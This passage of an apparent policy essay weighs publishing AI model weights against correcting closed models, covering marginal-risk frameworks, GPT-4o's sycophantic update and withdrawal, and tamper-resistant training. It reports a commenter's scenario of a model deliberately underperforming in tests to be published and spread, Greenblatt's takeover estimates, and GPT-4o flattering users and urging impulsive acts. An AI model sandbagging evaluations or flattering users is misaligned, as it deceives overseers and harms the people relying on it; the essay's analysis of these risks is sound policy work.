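A rule could also limit the pace of release without forbidding it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that a firm can expand but never shrink, and about which people learn both by using it and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. Such a cap suits a hosted service, whose developer can admit a thousand users in one month and ten thousand in the next, but it is hard to apply to published weights, which anyone can download on the first day.

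## The case for accepting spread and building defences

A third group doubts that a developer's decision largely determines whether people get a dangerous capability, as advocates of early release and advocates of testing first both tend to assume. If a rival will publish a similar model in a few months, withholding a model delays access only by those months. This group would rather ask how much a release adds to existing dangers and how well society can cope with them.

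The evidence for rapid spread is fairly good. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026. But these comparisons are of overall ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

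### What a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk they pose to society compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. A model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same description. Under their six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, an analyst should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what open models add, consider how easily people could build new defences, and state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

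When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make the studies wrong. They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, some of the models ran on a phone, and there was no good defence.

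The result for software flaws is now mostly out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models in this way. Since then, criminals and state-linked groups have used AI in real attacks, and OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The method is still useful, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Such dangers are a particular problem for a developer that can't recall its model.

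### The NTIA report and US policy since

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to which MIRI sent its submission, also analysed marginal risk. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies or less capable AI, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public.

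NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to monitor the best closed models as a sign of what open models would soon be able to do, to set a threshold for each risk, and to stay ready to restrict new releases. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during this period, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the ability from circulation. But the agency admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks, and that evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had released a model that posed it.

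President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025 and signed a narrower one on catastrophic AI risks in June 2026. The White House then drew up a framework for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. The framework would exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Exempt models might still face review later if their capabilities increase sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026).

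The exemption for open models directs government testing at models that their developers could still withdraw, and leaves out the ones that nobody can withdraw. It has some justification, since open models are less capable than the best closed ones and the administration doesn't want to lose ground to China. But it would make more sense if officials could tell in advance which open model was about to be much more capable than earlier ones.

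In July, 32 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. They conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers in December to preserve access (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). The White House has not fully backed openness, and its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves out open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026).

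### How small risks add up

A series of releases can be dangerous even if each one adds little risk, because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small increases can compound into a substantial one. Suppose that ten developers each release a model that raises the yearly risk of some disaster by 2%. Since 1.02¹⁰ is about 1.22, the risk ends up about 22% higher. NTIA's third condition is especially vulnerable to this problem, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

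One reply is that defences improve too. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 2% and better defences then cut it by 2%, the final risk is 1.02¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 99.6% of the original. This works only if someone builds defences against the right danger quickly enough. Better defences after the tenth release also can't reverse deaths already caused by an epidemic that started after the fifth.

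Defenders of open release can also argue that one firm's restraint achieves little if nine others publish anyway. That may be true for the firm, but it doesn't help a government write a rule for all ten, and each of the ten can offer the same excuse. NTIA itself warned that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute a new one. A regulator could instead measure the risk from every release against the level on a fixed date and cap the total increase. It would then have to decide which developers could use the allowance.

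### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2024 paper on marginal risk, have since argued that governments should concentrate on defences. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. That paper responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some models.

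Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the spread of AI is harder to limit than the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but it was feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, because its core techniques are widely known and adversaries can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep AI capabilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, even hosted access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that these powers would keep growing, and that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could still make the restrictions ineffective.

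Defences, in contrast, work no matter who built the attacker's model. Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cybersecurity. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. The response was to improve defences rather than restrict access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and improved their patching. They also adopted fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. Attackers could download fuzzers too, but defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

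To defend against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so defenders could stop an attack at several points.

The cybersecurity precedent is only partly reassuring. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do the same for people exposed to a new virus. Biological defences mostly have to work before an attack, so they are also a form of prevention, with much of the burden on DNA suppliers instead of AI developers. They still have an advantage over controlling models, because a supplier can keep refusing dangerous orders after the weights have spread.

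A more serious problem, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit, is that governments have not built enough of these defences. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI risks, and described recent industry-linked funding commitments in the tens of millions of dollars. Without a much larger effort, accepting spread has the same weakness as the patch-later approach, except that society has to supply the patch. Kapoor and Narayanan still think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

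### What nobody can take away

The irreversibility of publishing weights also protects people who rely on a model, because the developer can't later retire their copy, charge more for it, change its behaviour or cut off their country.

Researchers can repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model if its weights have been released. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers have already undermined this kind of replication by retiring models. A promise to preserve retired weights, such as Anthropic's, helps only if the company also restores access. Small firms can build a product on a released model without fearing that a supplier will withdraw it. The industry statement, in the text published by Microsoft (2026), warns that relying on closed models creates "single points of failure".

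The guarantee of continued access may matter most in poorer countries. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Bengio and colleagues warn that communities in low-resource regions could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights. For example, a health ministry that adapted an open model to a language no large company serves would keep the adapted model even if the developer went bankrupt or the developer's government imposed sanctions.

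But owning the weights doesn't guarantee the means to run them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the market for computing hardware, so the ministry could keep its model but lose its supply of chips. Permanent access also matters less to a user whose hosted service is unlikely to disappear. A developer that publishes weights can't give permanent access to researchers without also giving it to criminals.

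### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tries to weigh these benefits against a very large harm. He wrote it soon after Anthropic said that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. He estimates that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a deadly pandemic. The estimate is relative to a world where no such weights are public and closed models have strong safeguards, so a second similar release would presumably add far fewer deaths.

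Greenblatt doesn't spell out how he reaches his estimate of 100,000 deaths, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, but 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. The second is possible, since he stresses that the worst cases account for much of the risk.

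Greenblatt values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much, but he thinks publishing them would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies modify models freely and study their inner workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects both effects to reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control and take over, which he puts at roughly 30%.

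Greenblatt puts expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of 8 billion people. On that estimate, open weights would make up for a year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced the toll by one part in 16,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure that it is a benefit, because open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably harmful. Someone who expects a hundredth as many deaths would need open weights to reduce the toll by one part in 160.

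Greenblatt calls the lives lost "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for publication. But he advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against it, partly because the fight would hurt them politically. Unlike MIRI, he sees little value in opposing early releases to set a precedent. He would rather press companies to keep their safety commitments, test models properly and leave virology data out of training, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

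Perhaps the best objection in the comments is that safety researchers hardly use the largest open models. One commenter found little research on the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and much more on models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If small models provide most of the benefit and large ones most of the danger, developers could publish the small ones and withhold the rest. Someone pointed out in reply that researchers also use 70-billion-parameter models, some of which are close to the frontier.

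Another commenter worries that a dangerous model could deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, get published and then spread by itself. Publication would then cause the takeover that Greenblatt hopes it will help prevent. Others argue that a biological attack could impair society's judgement at a critical time, or that a state such as North Korea could adapt a powerful model it could not build itself. One commenter thinks the estimate is too high, because terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agrees that few would try, but thinks a small number of slightly competent attempts would justify his low probability.

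His verdict changes for more capable models. He thinks publishing weights will probably be harmful once models can copy themselves and survive without human help, or can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. He thinks publishing models that significantly accelerate biological weapons research would probably be harmful too, but he is less certain. He also opposes releases that reveal important new training methods to rivals. Giving safety researchers better access to closed models would weaken his case for publishing weights at any level of capability.

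Greenblatt guesses that large companies and governments probably won't want to publish the weights of models this capable, so he sees little need to campaign for a ban. But he acknowledges that they might underestimate a model, and a developer that did so might not discover its mistake until after people had downloaded the weights.

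## Can a closed model be taken back?

A developer that underestimates a closed model is better placed to correct the mistake, because it still controls the weights. Closed models are therefore the best case for the patch-later approach. GPT-4o is a useful test because OpenAI first rolled back an update to the model and later withdrew the model from ChatGPT.

### What the developer can still change

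O'Brien and colleagues drew up their five kinds of correction in 2023, when few people had written about what to do with a dangerous model already in use. Each kind leaves some harm out of reach:

| Correction | Examples | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block an account; admit only approved customers | Answers the blocked user has saved; a new account under another name |
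| Limiting frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Harm that takes only one answer |
| Restricting capabilities or features | Filter answers; retrain the model; stop customers from fine-tuning it | Requests that get around the filter or the training |
| Restricting uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools | Users who hide what they are doing; tasks that need no tools |
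| Shutting down | Take the model off the market; destroy it | Answers people have already acted on; people who depended on the model |

A developer can combine these measures. In a hypothetical case in the paper, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, and someone uses the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying those responsible. The limit hampers further attacks but doesn't reverse the damage already done to the government.

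O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. A new jailbreak may therefore bring those answers back. Only shutting the model down reliably takes an ability away from every user, provided that nobody has stolen the weights or trained a copy on the model's outputs.

Withdrawing a model is also the correction that harms customers most. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few people could have come to depend on either in that time. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products rely on it.

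### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

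Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. None of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

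An A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating as the model's training. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and testing, and a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely.

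The episode partly supports the argument for early release. Wide use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, but finding it didn't require millions of users, because a test for sycophancy would probably have caught it. OpenAI said it would add such tests, block launches over behaviour problems even when user ratings look good, and let volunteers try some updates first.

People who received the April update on the first day had it for four or five days, though the new system prompt softened it after about three. As in the pharmacy example, most of that time passed before anyone changed anything, so a faster rollback would not have helped much.

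The rollback could not undo decisions that people had already made. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many asked it for deeply personal advice. If the update led one in a million weekly users to make a bad decision, it affected about 500 people. OpenAI described no attempt to find or warn them.

The rollback did not rid GPT-4o of sycophancy. Staff had discussed the problem for some time before the update, and families have since alleged that the model contributed to several deaths.

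### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them needed more time to switch models for work such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Customers can therefore press a developer into reversing a withdrawal, which would be a problem if the model were dangerous.

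The restored service differed slightly from the old one. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had selected. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) describes this and later changes, which many users resented as much as the removal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over tone. It did not cite safety, although it had earlier said that GPT-5 caused less emotional reliance than GPT-4o.

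Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been higher, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. The percentage also understates the model's popularity if it counts everyone who used ChatGPT, because most users didn't pay and couldn't select GPT-4o.

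Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April. After that, no plan included it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* still lists GPT-4o among the older models that administrators can switch on, but also says the model is no longer available, so the list is probably out of date.

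Sources conflict about when access to GPT-4o ended in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 paper on GPT-4o and its successors, gives the date as February 2026. So does the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, but the article covers only "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label for the version then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept older versions, labeled by date, available for much longer. The table draws on OpenAI's help pages, its *Deprecations* list and a November 2026 update of that list.

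| Version of GPT-4o | Notice given | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 (3 April in some customers' custom GPTs) |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (API) | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Version of May 2024 (API) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Versions of August and November 2024 (API) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

Two dated versions still work in early December 2026. OpenAI gave three months' notice for them, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less.

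The fixed, dated versions of GPT-4o are not the model that ChatGPT users were protesting about. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to release the improved ChatGPT version as a dated one, but Wu found that it had never done so. The newest dated version is from November 2024.

Some users tried to rebuild the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using the API to set up their own versions on their computers, with the original GPT-4o helping to train them. Such a program can preserve old conversations and instructions, but it will stop working when OpenAI shuts off the version it calls. A separate model trained on saved answers would keep running, but it would only imitate the original. One developer had built an app with permanent memory around the later version of GPT-4o, and wrote in *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that the 2024 versions were "clearly not the same". The developer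 asked OpenAI to save a fixed copy and eventually release the model as open source.

### The harm that withdrawal does

Withdrawing a model can hurt people who rely on it, even if it protects others. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. One user, who had named the model Hugh, regretted not getting "a chance to say goodbye".

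Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 42% wanted access restored or maintained, while only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Few of these users seem to have thought that compensation could make up for the loss.

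Neither study can show how common such feelings were. Lai studied posts from 381 accounts and Wu studied posts from 6,270, all with the protest's hashtag. People may also exaggerate grief in public. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has so far checked only part of its work against a human reader's. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks healthy people may cope well with losing a favourite chatbot, but some users could grieve as they would for a friend.

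Some people take this attachment as a reason to withdraw the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. VentureBeat reports that an OpenAI researcher known online as roon saw the campaign as evidence that GPT-4o had become too good at catering to people's preferences. That may be right, but if a model has harmed people by encouraging dependence, withdrawing it overnight can harm them again. Even a patch can have this effect. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users experienced the change as their companion's death, according to research that Lai describes.

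Developers could reduce this harm by giving notice, and Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. How a company announces the change may also matter. Only 31 posts in Lai's sample described the switch in coercive terms, such as "forced", but 52% of them also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language.

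Withdrawing a model also creates a practical problem for businesses that use it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that its developers have had to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months, in every product built on it. They can't just swap in the new model, because they wrote their prompts for the old one. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites research showing that prompts can lose substantial accuracy when developers reuse them unchanged on another model. A replacement may also score well overall but get some questions wrong that the old model got right. If the pharmacy chain in the earlier example had to change models, it would need to check its dosage advice again, because the new model could introduce the kind of error the withdrawal was meant to prevent.

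Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose more, because their versions stop working when the underlying model does, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI stops accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs eight days earlier, so a company that waits until the shutdown can't use that service to train a replacement. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

Long notice periods help these customers, but if a model is dangerous, people could go on misusing it during six months' notice. An emergency shutdown gives customers no time to prepare, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the disruption could lead to deaths. They recommend that developers arrange a fallback in advance, such as an older model or human staff. A developer with a fallback can justify acting on weaker evidence of danger.

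The damage to scientific replication is easier to count. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to find the models named in the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022. They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, in 5,242 papers. In 3,715 of these mentions (41.6%), the model had already been retired when the paper was published or had a retirement date within two years of publication. The model had already been retired in 256 of them. About a third of the papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 were published after it was no longer available through Anthropic.

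The true share is now higher, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no end date. The two models account for 1,426 papers in their table. If all of these papers fell within the two-year window, the share would rise to about 58%, but those published before mid-January 2025 fall outside it. Wolfrath and colleagues' own study is also affected, because they extracted the model names with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will remove from its API in January.

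A finding can still be true after the model behind it is retired, and other researchers may be able to confirm it with a different model. But if a paper reports how accurately GPT-4 diagnosed a set of patients, researchers can check that figure only by running GPT-4 again. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require that papers state the exact version of every model used. For work that must stay repeatable, such as support for clinical guidelines, they recommend open-weight models, with the weights archived alongside the paper.

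## Can published weights be contained?

A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw after publishing a model's weights can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, but neither step removes copies that other people have already downloaded. For the same reason, researchers who archive the weights can repeat a study years later.

### After the original is gone

Suppose people hold a million copies of a model, and the developer persuades the owners of 99.9% of them to delete the file. Any owner of the remaining thousand copies can put the model back online, where others can copy it again. By contrast, a car maker that recalls 99.9% of its faulty cars removes nearly all of the danger, because nobody can copy the remaining cars.

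Stopping downloads is still worthwhile. It can slow a model's spread, and a developer can also publish a safer replacement so that people stop using the old version sooner, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. These measures work best on people who never wanted the dangerous ability.

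People also publish modified versions of open models under new names, so a hosting platform that removes the original can miss its descendants. Researchers are developing watermarks for weights, and statistical tests that show whether one model descends from another. A determined person can defeat these methods, and a successful match identifies a copy but doesn't disable it. Licences don't help much either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads a modified version.

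The developer may never learn that someone has misused the model. The host of a closed model can watch for misuse, but someone who runs a model on their own machine sends the developer no data about how they use it. A developer might learn of a crime committed with downloaded weights only after police seize a computer.

Even well-meaning users may not install a corrected version. If hundreds of businesses have built products on one open model, all those products inherit its flaws, and each business has to decide whether to update. Testing a new version costs money, as customers of retired closed models have found, and an open model has no shutdown date that forces businesses to switch.

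The largest open models are a partial exception, because few people can run them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. But attackers can rent servers, and a skilled group that strips a model's safeguards can share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves.

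### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Stephen Casper of MIT and 21 co-authors published in March 2026, reports that people have already done this to thousands of text models. Researchers are asking whether a developer can make such retraining slow and expensive.

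One approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer adjusts the weights again after the main training to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of training examples or more. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked these defences, even the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

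These results are hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Until developers agree on a standard like this, a claim that a model resists tampering means little unless outsiders have tried to tamper with the model.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) They trained several models of the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying the amount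 of biology in the training data.

The filter used a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that are common in papers relevant to biological threats. It flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8.4% of all documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those about ordinary biology, so that phase lost only about 5% of its documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

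O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The standard question set was a poor test, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

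In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subjects that had been filtered out. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. The effect of the filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning, which matters because most people who adapt a model don't intend to make it dangerous.

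This is the most encouraging result on durable safeguards so far, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens used in the attack are only about 0.06% of the models' original training text, and a government laboratory could use far more. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. An additional defence helped, but none of the models withstood every combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for a long technical paper that a beginner would need help to understand.

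Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not for general behaviour such as toxicity. One attempt to use filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. The researchers consider it an open question whether filtering can remove skills closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking software, which overlaps with defending it.

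A developer that filters training data has to choose what to leave out before training begins, when it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. If the filter misses something, the developer may have to train the model again from the start, and that helps only if it hasn't yet published the weights.

Casper and colleagues divide the unsolved technical work into 16 problems in five areas:

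| Area | Number of problems | What researchers don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter huge collections in many languages; how harmless data can produce dangerous abilities |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using dangerous information it looks up |
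| Tests for tampering | 4 | How to set a common standard; which changes to test for the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to check thousands of models |
| Release in stages | 3 | Whether users could reconstruct parts of a model that the developer withholds; how to make such split models affordable; whether special hardware or encryption could restrict use |
| Tracing models | 3 | How to identify a model reliably, find its ancestors and prove how somebody trained it |

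None of the 16 problems is about recovering copies of released weights. The work on tracing would help investigators after a release, and the rest is mostly useful beforehand.

### What open-weight developers do about it

Since safeguards in the weights are unreliable, much depends on the decision to publish, which developers often make with little evidence about tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing the model could add new biological risks, and the company published it anyway. The same paper quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that such tests can show that a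 system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt by an open-weight developer to account for irreversibility. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The two organizations want stricter thresholds for open weights because nobody can recall them after release. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted service may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can download.

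Concordia AI and Z.AI propose that a developer set a threshold by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced group could make it do after altering it. The developer would then compare the combined danger with society's ability to withstand harm. The result can change over time. For example, a model that was too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable the next if DNA suppliers begin to screen every order.

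The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a "green" model with ordinary precautions, should release a "yellow" one in stages or restrict who gets access to it, and should suspend the release of a "red" one. If a developer discovers only after publishing a model that it is red, Concordia AI and Z.AI say that mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Hosting platforms can restrict access and businesses that use the model can strengthen their own controls, but the developer can do little alone. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend society-wide defences as the main approach, whereas this framework treats them as a fallback for when release controls have failed.

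The framework's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much stricter its thresholds should be. It relies on a "holistic judgment" by a company that may have strong commercial reasons to publish. Still, Z.AI has followed some of its own advice. In August 2026 it let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. This is close to hosting first and publishing later, which came out best in the earlier worked example.

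Moonshot went further. On 24 October 2026 it announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed this data from both the training text and the practice exercises, while trying to preserve the model's general coding skills. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week earlier, so the company may have been thinking of the law as well as safety.

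Moonshot's results suggest that Casper and colleagues were right to doubt whether filtering can separate hacking from programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The filtered biology models fell to the level of guessing, but K3.1 Pro lost only about a tenth of its score and still did better than its predecessor. The 81.0% score is for the model as Moonshot trained it, and somebody with the weights could try to restore the lost ability.

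The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a fairly lenient test of marginal risk, because the frontier includes closed models whose developers monitor users and block attacks. An open model slightly worse than the best closed one could pass the test and still be the first to make its abilities available to people whom no closed developer would serve.

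### How much harm has followed

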